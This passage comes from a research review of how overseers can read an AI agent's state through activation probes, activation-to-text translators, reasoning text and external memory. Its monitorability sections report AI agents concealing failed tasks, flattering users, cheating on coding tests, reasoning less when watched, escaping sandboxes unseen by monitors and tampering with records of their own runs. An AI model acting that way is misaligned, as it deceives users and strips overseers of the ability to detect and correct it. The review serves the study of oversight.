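Just before the search, a probe can tell fairly well that the user has asked for a particular area, but it usually can't tell which one. When Dokme and Heck wrote the slot's name into the model's output, though, the same probe recovered the value at that position with an accuracy of .618 to .942. A monitor that reads activations could use this, but it would give little warning, because by then the model is about to write the value in plain text.

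A change of mind is harder. These models process text from left to right, and the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Nothing the user says later can alter the activations at the word "centre". In 304 cases where a user changed a value, the probe could still pick out the old value where the user had first stated it, with an accuracy of .868 to .898. It picked out the new value at its own position with an accuracy of .885 to .941. (The probe had to choose between the two values, so guessing would score .5.)

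An overseer needs to know which of the two values is current, and on this the probe scored close to chance, at .477 to .576. Some of the models did much better. Dokme and Heck built pairs of conversations that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue about which one applied. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly in both conversations of a pair 72% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only 3% of the time. On the items where the probe was wrong, the three models that did best at this task still chose correctly between 76% and 82% of the time. Those models were evidently working out which value was current in some way that the probe couldn't detect.

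### Append, select, deploy

A probe can show that the old value is readable, but not that it influences the model, so Dokme and Heck also intervened. When they blocked the models from attending to the words in which the user had stated a value, the share of correct values fell from .473–.605 to .202–.239. Blocking an equally long stretch of other text made almost no difference. When they swapped in the activations from a matching conversation with a different value, the models mostly switched to that value. This is evidence that the models use the value held in their activations.

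They then compared 214 pairs of conversations in which the same value appeared in the same place but was current in one and out of date in the other. Hiding a current value lowered the model's preference for it by an average of 14.66 on a logarithmic scale, while hiding an outdated one lowered it by 6.31. Some drop is expected in both cases because the hidden words were the only mention of the value, so the informative result is the difference between the two drops. An outdated value keeps some of its influence on the model's preference, but less than half.

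Its influence doesn't steadily fade, either. On the turn when the user changed the value, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the models depended more on the *old* mention, and in the other four there was no clear difference. (The models may also have picked up the value from later text that repeated it, which this experiment didn't measure.)

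Dokme and Heck call this pattern append, select, deploy. When the traveller asks first for the centre and then for the north, "north" is appended to the conversation and "centre" stays where it was. The model must then select "north" as the area that applies now and deploy it in the search. A classical tracker makes the selection once, when it overwrites the slot, and a developer can check it there, but these models have no such place.

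Suppose the search goes out with no area in it at all. From the search alone, an investigator can't tell what went wrong. Dokme and Heck sorted omissions like this one using the slot probe and a test of which value the model preferred once it had the slot's name. The Qwen 7B model left out 687 constraints that should have been in its searches:

| What the measurements indicated | Omissions | Repaired by supplying only the slot's name |
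|---|---|---|
| The slot did not register as active | 230 | 48% |
| The slot was active, but the model preferred a wrong value | 38 | 13% |
| The slot was active and no wrong value was preferred, yet the constraint never reached the search | 197 | 93% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55% |

The repair rates fit the diagnoses fairly well. If the model already favours the right value but hasn't written it down, writing "area:" for it usually repairs the omission. If it favours the wrong value, the prompt makes it write that value. The smaller Llama model showed the same ordering, with much lower repair rates. This would be useful to an investigator, but a third of the omissions in the table remain unclear, and Dokme and Heck present the categories as working diagnoses, not as separate mechanisms inside the model.

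In other cases the models searched for a value that the user had already replaced. Hiding the old mention corrected 17 of 28 such errors by Qwen 7B and 47 of 121 by Llama 8B, while hiding unrelated text corrected 7% to 11%. The old mention therefore caused some of these errors. Hiding it isn't a deployable fix, because that requires already knowing which mention is out of date.

### Correcting a search from the activations

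Dokme and Heck used these findings to build a controller that edits the search the model has written, rather than the model's activations. For example, the traveller might want a cheap hotel in the north with parking, but the model's search might include only the area and price.

1. The slot probe reads the activations just before the search and gives each slot a probability of being active. For parking it might be 0.85.
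2. The controller proposes adding any missing slot above 0.70 and deleting any included slot below 0.50. In between, it keeps the model's own decision.
3. Ordinary software looks through the user's turns for the latest explicit value of a slot to be added, and finds that the user asked for parking. It also blocks a deletion if the user's words still support the slot.
4. The software checks that the edited search is valid. If it isn't, the model's original search goes ahead.

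The probe thus supplies the structure and the transcript the values, which matches what was readable in the activations and in the transcript. Dokme and Heck compared the controller with two kinds of explicit tracker, on five of the models and 1,000 simulated users' goals per model. With one, the language model itself wrote out the full state before each search, with up to ten examples in its prompt. The other was T5, a small separate model they trained for the job.

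| System | Task success | Exactly correct searches | Correct searches it spoiled | Time added per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | .272 | .318 | none | none |
| Best prompted tracker | .363 | .393 | 48% | 813 to 1,249 ms |
| Trained T5 tracker | .372 | .549 | 35% | 95 to 101 ms |
| Controller | .371 | .621 | 3.5% | 5 to 7 ms |
| Correct search supplied by the experimenters | .423 | .983 | not applicable | not applicable |

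(The timings come from the two smallest Qwen and Llama models on a single graphics processor.)

The controller and the trained tracker are tied on task success, but the controller is clearly better at writing exact searches. A tracker replaces the whole search, including the parts that were right, and the trained one made about 0.65 harmful changes per goal, against 0.07 for the controller. All of the success rates are low. Most conversations failed even when the correct search was supplied, so much of the problem arose after the search.

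The probe adds information beyond the text. In replays of logged searches with Qwen 7B, the controller got 71% exactly right, compared with 59% for the best version without a working probe. But the controller also misses errors that the probe can't detect. It restored 83% of the constraints that the model had only failed to write down, but just 13% of those where the model preferred a wrong value.

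This system still depends on an explicit state schema and labels, but they have moved from the running system into its training and supporting software. Dokme and Heck trained the probe on MultiWOZ's labelled belief states, so it can output only the slots in MultiWOZ's schema. Hand-written rules find the values in the user's words, using a vocabulary taken from the database.

An overseer would get a probability for each slot and a list of the edits, which anyone could log. The probabilities record uncertainty, which a written state line doesn't. But the results all concern reliability, and nobody tested whether a person with these probabilities would catch more mistakes. Dokme and Heck say the controller isn't meant as a safety mechanism where the stakes are high. The models are also small by late-2026 standards. Larger models found it easier to choose the current value, so the leading models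 probably make fewer of these errors, though the old mention must remain in the activations of any model built this way.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the properties it was trained to detect. Nobody includes a label for "this conversation is a test", for instance, although an agent's estimate of whether it is being tested could well change how it acts. Several research groups have therefore tried to translate activations into open-ended text.

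*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model. The first is left unchanged and supplies activations. The second is trained to turn an activation into text, and the third to turn that text back into an activation. Both are scored on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. The third copy receives only the text, so the text has to carry the information needed to rebuild the activation. When applied to Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a rhyming couplet, the method produced text that mentioned the word "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line.

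That score does not directly reward text for being true. A passage gets the maximum score if the third copy can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not it would inform a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the explanations became more informative over training in all three Claude models they tested.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports what the company found when it used the method in safety testing. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model took the situation for a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. If these explanations are right, they reveal part of the model's picture of its situation that was missing from its written output.

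Anthropic also ran an auditing game. It trained a model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an auditor had to work out the motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Although the auditor usually failed even with the translations, this experiment measures help to an overseer, which most of the evidence on explicit state does not.

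The translations can be wrong. One wrongly described the text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch that error by checking the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's internal computation the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes across many translations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The translator is also a language model, so it may add plausible details from its own general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates whether translations of this kind represent what the examined model has encoded.

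Even an accurate translation could mislead someone overseeing the travel agent. The activations at the word "centre" still encode the centre after the user has switched to the north. An accurate translation of them would mention the centre, and an overseer could easily take that for the agent's current belief. The translation wouldn't show whether the value was going to affect the search. The method also writes hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it translates, so translating every position in a long transcript would take too much computation.

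Tools that need fewer resources give less detailed readings. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how a model's activations at each layer affect its later output, and uses this to list the concepts those activations represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy contributions and more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

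Interpretability teams used to aim mainly at a full account of how a network works. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving towards more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because models' written reasoning, which is easier to use as evidence, may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

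## Reasoning text as a record of state

Most leading language models write out some reasoning before they act or answer, sometimes thousands of words of it. In this text, a model may restate the request, work out intermediate results, revise its conclusions and settle on a next step. For many agents it is the closest thing to a readable belief state, and no designer has to write a schema for it first. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Much of that fragility depends on whether a model needs to write out its reasoning at all.

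### A scratchpad the model reads back

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of a calculation it can do before writing something. What it writes becomes part of its input, so a written result can enter again at the first layer and the calculation can continue from there. The model can also use its activations from earlier positions, but these only pass information to later layers, so they can't restart the calculation from the first layer.

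Suppose the traveller will pay at most £300 for three nights, and a hotel in the north charges £85 a night plus £12 for parking. The model might write, "Three nights is 255 and parking is 36, so the total is 291. That's under 300, so I can book." When it decides whether to book, it can read the 291 instead of working it out again. If someone changed 291 to 319 before the decision and the model then declined to book, this would be causal use, because the decision would have depended on the written figure.

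Deleting the sentence "They want the north now, so the first search no longer applies" might change nothing, because the user's message is still in the context window and the model can get "north" directly from there. The sentence is closer to commentary on a decision the model could have reached without it, but to a reader it looks just like the working in the budget example.

The difficulty of a task is a rough guide to which kind of text an overseer is reading. The more steps the task needs beyond what the model can do in one pass, the more of the model's state has to go through the text. A leading model can surely do even the budget sum without writing anything down, so that text may not carry state the model needs. Editing the text is a better test, though the result can be ambiguous. If the model ignores the false 319, it may have detected the error and redone the sum. Continuing with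 the false figure would show that the model uses the figure when it is there, but not that it needed to write it down.

Reasoning text is a log, like a transcript, so the reader has to find the model's most recent statement about each fact. Outsiders often can't see the full text. When OpenAI compared models from several companies in 2025, it had to leave out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series because Google and Anthropic gave customers only summaries of the reasoning.

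### Measuring what a monitor can learn

That comparison comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2025. The study defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of an agent's actions, such as whether those actions will cause harm. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, an agent that reasons accurately in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

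To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer, but it is hard to be certain why a model did something. Guan and colleagues address this problem with three kinds of test.

In an *intervention* test, researchers change one thing in the agent's input, see whether its behaviour changes, and ask the monitor whether the change in input influenced the agent. For example, they give a model a patient's case notes with one section missing and then with the section restored. In another test, they place an attribute such as gender in an agent's stored memories of a user and ask for advice on a topic such as personal finance. The monitor must judge whether the stored attribute affected the advice.

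Even then, researchers usually can't tell which individual answers the intervention changed. Suppose a model that is guessing picks option D on 25% of multiple-choice questions. Given a hint that D is correct, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it now picks D 85% of the time. Because the rate rose by 60 percentage points, at least 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%, of the D answers must be due to the hint. The true share in this example is 94%, but it can't be calculated from the two rates alone. A monitor therefore gets a full score for detection on this test if it flags at least 71% of the D answers.

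A *process* test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One problem gives the average lifetime of a muon, a short-lived particle, and the distance it travels before it decays, and asks for its speed. Physicists listed three valid methods, each relying on particular results from relativity. A model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find evidence that it did.

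An *outcome-property* test relies on a fact that researchers can establish from the result. For example, they might set a coding task that is impossible to do honestly. If the code passes its tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own reasoning models. Guan and colleagues varied what it could see:

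| Condition | What the monitor read |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The reasoning text, without tool calls, tool results or the final answer |
| Actions only | Tool calls, tool results and the final answer |
| All messages | Everything above |

The score multiplies two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0, because it never clears an innocent case. (In process tests, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model took no valid route, so there are no clear negatives. Guan and colleagues set the second rate to 1 there.)

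Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so they can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to an overseer's workload. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 involve misconduct. The monitor that scores 0.76 would catch 8 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. They say, based on experience rather than measurement, that false alarms haven't been much of an obstacle when similar monitors are used on OpenAI's internal coding agents.

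### What the reasoning adds to the actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes, for general readers, a study of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitors that saw only actions did fairly badly overall. Monitors that saw only the reasoning text did much better, and the summary reports that this advantage held in almost every setting. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor.

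This is evidence about oversight as well as reliability, and it fits the hotel example. A monitor can't spot the mistake from the request for a central room alone. If the agent has just written that the user wants the centre, a monitor that has read the user's last message can catch the mistake.

Guan and colleagues found exceptions in a group of tests where the agent couldn't complete its task because its tools failed or vital information was missing. The misconduct was hiding this from the user, and in some cases the reasoning gave no sign of the deception. They suggest that an agent doesn't need to reason before claiming that it has finished, so its reasoning text may not mention the lie. In such cases, a monitor would do better to ask for a record showing that the task was done than to read more of the reasoning.

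Reasoning text was also a poor guide to flattery. In a test called Scruples, models judged who was in the wrong in real anecdotes, and researchers checked whether the models changed their verdicts to suit the user. OpenAI describes monitorability on this test as very low.

Follow-up questions may help an investigator. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it, for instance, whether it had relied on a hint. Monitors did better when they could read the model's new reasoning, and gained less from its reply alone. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. An overseer would need to take this extra step only when something looked wrong, though an account written afterwards may be a plausible reconstruction rather than a record of what happened.

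All the monitors in the study were OpenAI models. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the scores of OpenAI's agents, since a related model's writing style may be easier for a monitor to follow.

### Does the text have to be faithful?

Reasoning text is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Critics of monitoring point out that it may often be unfaithful, because much of a model's computation never appears in the text. Guan and colleagues accept this but argue that it matters less than people think, because every view of an agent is partial, including a list of its actions or the activations at one layer. An overseer needs to be able to identify the property in question, and text can be good enough for that without being a full account.

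This argument is convincing for a monitor meant to stop bad actions. If the agent writes "centre" and is about to book in the centre, the monitor can block the payment whether or not the written word caused the booking.

This argument is less convincing for an investigator, because reasoning text could predict the booking perfectly and still give the wrong reason for it. Editing the text also wouldn't correct the agent unless the model then used the edited text.

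Reasoning text can also be monitorable without being a good record of state. Each test measures one property that the researchers chose in advance. A high score on a test for cheating doesn't mean that the text mentions the user's need for step-free access, or that what it does mention is true. The process tests come closest to checking the text against the work itself, but they cover only mathematics and physics problems.

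### How much models still need to write

There were good reasons to expect reasoning text to stay informative. Models learn to reason through *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This tends to favour reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer. OpenAI also avoids directly rewarding or punishing the text for its style or content, so training does little to encourage text that hides information.

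Guan and colleagues measured monitorability during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early and then mostly held steady, although it fell noticeably in the middle of the Codex run. They concluded that reinforcement learning wasn't materially reducing monitorability at that scale, but warned that two runs are few and that pressure to keep reasoning short could still teach a model to compress it. They also deliberately trained a smaller model to write uninformative reasoning. Its text became much shorter and later included meaningless filler words, and the tests detected the decline in monitorability.

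In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, another encouraging result. A model that can't keep a subject out of its reasoning when asked would presumably also struggle to leave it out for its own purposes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that may make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling the reasoning it does write. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes in network design improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models produced, can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability,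 but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

This doesn't quite contradict the earlier finding on reinforcement learning. The 2025 study measured how much monitors could learn from the reasoning text, whereas control over that text is an ability a model could use to reveal less.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes the weakening that the institute found in its pre-release tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best result among the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the model took.

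A 40-minute problem has many intermediate results, and Astra can evidently work through them in its activations. Inferring a routine fact about the world, such as which part of town a traveller wants, is far easier. A leading model's reasoning text about such facts is therefore probably commentary, and probably was even before the latest models. Long, complicated tasks are different, because an agent may have to combine hundreds of results over several hours. But the figures don't show when a model needs to write out its reasoning, because a problem's difficulty for a student isn't the same as the number of steps a network must do in sequence.

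The institute also explicitly told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without such instructions.

Some models also seem to write differently when they think someone is reading. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. OpenAI found that its agents wrote markedly less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The reasoning text an auditor sees in tests may therefore differ from what the agent writes at work.

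If the reasoning becomes less useful, monitors will have to rely more on actions, but monitoring actions can also fail. The institute asked models to escape a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected simulation, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute ran the tests with the model's safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

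Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents had sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own runs. The agents' reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and METR, an outside evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. So reasoning text can still reveal serious misconduct, including attempts to tamper with other records.

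The institute considers monitoring still useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Developers could keep their models reasoning in readable text, though this would make the models somewhat less capable or require more computing. They have been aware of the issue for a while. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

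### Would a required state field help?

If a model can't be relied on to mention the state, a developer can require the agent to fill in a field before or alongside each decision, such as the user's current wishes or whether a stored note is still valid. Software can check that the field is there, and an overseer doesn't have to search through pages of reasoning. Adding the field only takes a change to the prompt.

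Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, a study from August, tested whether such a field improves decisions. A model sees four records from a user's history and a new task, and has to decide what to do with the remembered information. There are four possible states, each with its own correct action. The hotel would fit in like this:

| State of the memory | Correct action | What it might mean for the hotel |
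|---|---|---|
| Active | Use it | The user asked for the north, and this still applies |
| Stale or irrelevant | Ignore it | The north was for a different trip |
| Conflicting or superseded | Update it | The user later asked for the centre |
| Underspecified | Ask the user | The records don't settle which area this trip needs |

Structured prompts had appeared to bring large gains on an earlier set of 480 examples. But the prompts differed in several ways at once, and none of the examples had "ignore" as the correct action. A program that only counted words could choose the right action about 90% of the time, so a model could have done well on wording alone.

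Chen and colleagues therefore built 160 matched cases from 40 scenarios. Each scenario has four versions with exactly the same task text, and only the history changes, so that each version calls for a different action. Two people checked every case without seeing the intended answers and agreed with all of them. The researchers then ran each case three times on two openly available models, changing one part of the prompt at a time:

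| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the action only | 44.0% correct | 54.8% correct |
| A request for the action and a state field | 44.6% | 58.1% |
| A request for the action only, with definitions of the four states | 53.1% | 59.8% |

The field added 0.6 percentage points for Llama and 3.3 for GPT-OSS, and neither gain is statistically significant. A modest benefit for GPT-OSS remains possible, because its 95% interval runs from 0 to 6.7 points. Showing the definitions without asking the model to write down a state added 9.2 points for Llama and 5.0 for GPT-OSS, and both gains are significant.

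Chen and colleagues caution that their state definitions may have helped only by explaining the answer options a second time, because the definitions list the states in the same order as the actions and closely paraphrase them. They therefore don't conclude that understanding the states helps and reporting them doesn't.

The small average effect of the field also hides some large shifts. With the field, Llama chose "use" 17.5 points more often and "ask" 14.2 points less often. Of the cases where it should ask the user, it identified 15% without the field and under 1% with it. GPT-OSS chose "ignore" more often and "update" less often, and became somewhat better at identifying when to ask. A developer who looked only at Llama's overall accuracy would think the field was harmless and miss that the model had almost stopped checking with the user.

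Replacing the sentences in the history with labelled entries for subject, attribute and value didn't help either. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points for Llama and 7.9 for GPT-OSS, so the difficulty doesn't seem to have come from extracting facts from ordinary prose.

For an overseer, the accuracy of the field matters more than its effect on the decision. In a related experiment where the models stated the memory's state first, Llama gave the correct state 41.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 55.8%. The field was readable and always present, but wrong about half the time. The same could happen to a status ledger an agent writes for itself.

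Chen and colleagues also had ordinary software choose the action from the state the model gave, so that the state field alone determined the decision. The software chose the correct action 46.9% of the time for Llama and 52.5% for GPT-OSS, about the same as when the models chose directly. An overseer could have corrected such an agent by editing that one field, but would have had to do so in about half the cases.

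These are older models, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably identify the states more accurately. The study didn't test whether the agent would carry out the action it chose, or whether a person who could see the field would catch more errors.

### Why a supplied label doesn't show causal use

One further experiment looks at first like a test of causal use. The researchers put a state label into the prompt themselves, sometimes the correct one and sometimes a wrong one, and watched what the models chose:

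| Label in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% correct | 53.1% correct |
| Correct | 52.7% | 65.0% |
| Wrong | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Changing the label clearly changed the actions, with a gap of about 15 points between correct and wrong labels for both models. But each state in this test goes with exactly one action. For example, "conflicting or superseded" always means "update", so giving a model the label nearly gives it the answer. The label could therefore change the model's choices by working as a hint, even if the model doesn't use it as a description of the user's situation.

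The experimenters also supplied the label, so the result doesn't show that a model acts on a state it writes itself. The model might choose "update" first and then fill in the matching state, and the field would look the same. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the experiment shows causal use, and present it only as a measure of how sensitive the models are to labels.

A proper test would start from a state the agent wrote itself, with values that don't reveal the action. The tester would change the area from "north" to "centre" and give the agent different tasks. A hotel search should now cover the centre, while a question about check-out times at a hotel the user has already booked should get the same answer as before. The user's original message should stay in the context window so that the test can show whether the agent follows the edited field or goes back to the transcript.

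## External memory as evidence of what an agent knows

An agent can't use its earlier reasoning about a hotel when the same traveller plans another trip next month, because that text is no longer in the context window. Anything the agent needs to know across sessions has to be stored in its external memory. Most of these stores hold ordinary sentences, so their contents can be read as a list of what the agent knows about the user. Whether that reading is correct depends on how entries are added and retrieved.

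### From a conversation to a memory and back

Suppose that in March a traveller mentions, while booking a hotel, that they can't manage stairs after a knee operation. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, describe how a memory system called Mem0 handles remarks like this one:

1. *Extract.* After each exchange, a language model lists the facts worth keeping, such as "User can't climb stairs after a knee operation."
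2. *Decide.* Software converts each fact into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the existing memories with the closest embeddings. A second call to the language model then chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one or delete an old one. Some other systems can also merge entries.
3. *Store.* The software carries out that choice and saves the result.
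4. *Retrieve.* When the traveller comes back in May, the software converts the new request into an embedding and fetches the few closest memories, say five.
5. *Insert.* It puts those five into the prompt, and the model reads them along with the request.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, write the storing half of such a process as a formula:

mₜ = T(mₜ₋₁, eₜ, oₜ)

Here mₜ is the store after turn t, eₜ is what the user revealed in that turn, oₜ is the operation the system chose, such as writing or merging an entry, and T is the rule that carries it out. The equation has the same form as the belief update in the tiger problem. That update keeps everything about the past that bears on the present, but T isn't guaranteed to. If the extraction model leaves out the knee, and the system doesn't keep the original messages where it can search them, the agent has lost the fact for good.

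Retrieval can fail even when storage worked. "Find me somewhere cheap in Leeds" has little to do with knees, so the note about stairs may not be among the five closest memories. The agent might then book a third-floor room in a building with no lift, even though the note is in its memory. An investigator who opened the store afterwards would find the note and might conclude that the agent had ignored it. To check whether the agent had received the note, they would need a log of which memories the software put into the prompt.

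### What a reader can make of different stores

Zhu and Wu compare eleven memory systems, one of which is made by their employer, Zero Labs. They therefore have a commercial interest in their verdicts on the other ten, but the mechanics they describe show how much the format matters to a reader.

| Kind of store | What the March remark might become | What a reader can't easily tell |
|---|---|---|
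| Plain text notes | "12 March: can't manage stairs after knee operation. Needs a lift." | Whether a later rewrite left something out |
| Extracted facts | "User can't climb stairs." | What the user actually said, and what the entry replaced |
| Knowledge graph | A link from the user to "stairs", labelled "can't manage", valid from March | Whether the user stated the link or a model inferred it |
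| Vector store of past messages | The original message, with a list of numbers | Which messages are out of date, and which ones a search will return |

Plain notes are the easiest to read. Mastra's system, for example, has no search. One model condenses the conversation into a dated log that stays in the context window permanently, and another rewrites the log when it gets too long. An overseer benefits because the log is the same text that the agent reads on every turn. But rewriting deletes observations that the system treats as superseded, and doesn't link the remaining ones back to the conversation. The system also uses tens of thousands of tokens per turn on one benchmark, whether or not the turn needs memory.

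Extracted facts are short, and a reader can check them one at a time, like slots without a schema. But when Mem0 updates a fact, the old value disappears. Once the traveller has recovered, the store may contain only "User can manage stairs", and someone investigating a complaint about the March booking would find no mention of the knee. Another system, Memobase, deletes the original messages after processing them, so nobody can check its entries against what the user said.

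A *knowledge graph* represents things such as people and hotels as points, and the relations between them as links. Zep dates its links, and when a new fact contradicts an old one, it marks the old link as no longer valid instead of deleting it. A reader can therefore look up what the store held in March as well as what it holds now. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, describes a similar system called Engram. It records when each fact was true and, separately, when the system learned it. An investigator could use the two dates to tell whether an agent ignored the knee or hadn't yet been told about it. Zep requires a lot of extra processing, since each message sets off a series of model calls.

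A *vector store* finds entries by their embeddings. It usually keeps the text alongside each embedding, so people can read the entries, and if these are the user's original messages, the wording is unchanged. It is harder to tell which entries matter. As Ding and colleagues point out, nothing in an embedding shows that a passage has expired or that a later one replaced it. A reader also can't tell which passages a particular request will retrieve without running the search. Many systems combine these designs. Mem0, for example, keeps its extracted facts in a vector store.

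All of these can be read in some way. Ding and colleagues also list research systems that can't be read, such as ElasticMem, which retrieves memories as the network's own hidden states. That is close to what worried the experts AISI interviewed.

### Rebuilding a user from the store

Developers usually judge an agent's memory by what the agent does with it, such as whether the agent answers later questions correctly. Ma and colleagues examined the stored memory directly. They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits covering skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and how they like to be helped. For example, a user might want blunt feedback or have had an early experience that still affects their decisions.

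For every trait, the researchers wrote an ordinary task on a neighbouring topic that didn't mention the trait. A separate checker saw only the task and rejected or rewrote it if it gave the trait away. The traits had to come out in conversation, as they would with a real person. In one published case, a user asks how to decide whether to pay off a loan early. Over the next few turns, they insist on keeping three to six months of expenses in reserve and refuse to give that up for a small saving. An attentive listener could learn a good deal about the user's attitude to risk from these replies.

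Each user went through 31 tasks with the agent, whose memory carried over from one to the next. Another language model then tried to infer each trait from the memory store, without seeing the conversations. In one run it had the whole store, and in another it had only the five entries that the system's own search returned for a query about the trait. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The recovery score weights the five trait categories equally.

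They compared five set-ups, one of which had no memory:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery from the whole store | Recovery from five search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0 | not applicable |
| Every message, word for word | 99.9% | .624 | .503 |
| A-Mem, linked notes that the system revises | 99.9% | .611 | .540 |
| Mem0, extracted facts | 99.9% | .613 | .473 |
| Mem-T, a model trained to manage memory | 99.9% | .130 | .465 |

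(Mem-T's .130 isn't comparable with the others. Its stores averaged 471 entries of about 1,000 characters, which was more than the reading model could take in at once. An auditor who planned to read everything would have the same problem.)

The agent with no memory finished as many tasks as the rest, and its help suited the user nearly as well, scoring 4.59 out of 5 against 4.62 to 4.66. An auditor who watched only these tasks couldn't have told an agent with a detailed picture of its user from one with none. This is partly due to the design, in which the user supplied whatever each task required as it went along. In a follow-up test that asked for answers in keeping with a particular user, the three memory systems tested scored 3.72 to 3.77 on the parts most dependent on memory, and the agent without memory scored 3.39. So behaviour can reveal that a memory exists if the test calls for one,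 though even this test hardly separated the three systems.

Recovery of about 0.6 seems to reflect difficulty in inferring traits from what people said more than loss of what they revealed. In Ma and colleagues' table, the word-for-word store scored only .624 even though it contains every message. Mem0 did almost as well with about two-fifths as much text, so extraction seems to have lost very little. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to systems that keep the raw conversation without turning it into compact statements about the user, which may also be right. Some of the shortfall may also come from judging errors. When people reviewed 30 failures that a model had attributed to memory, they confirmed in only 22 that the user had revealed the information.

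This result is rather awkward for an auditor, because a competent reader had a complete log of 31 conversations and still couldn't reconstruct the state of the person in them.

Recovery from the whole store shows what the system has retained, which matters for privacy and for an investigation. Recovery from the search results is closer to showing what the agent could have used, and it was lower by .07 to .14 in the three comparable systems. The word-for-word store led on one measure and A-Mem on the other, so the best archive wasn't the easiest to search. An auditor who reads only the full store will tend to overestimate what the agent could have used, while one who relies on the agent's own search will miss information the company still holds.

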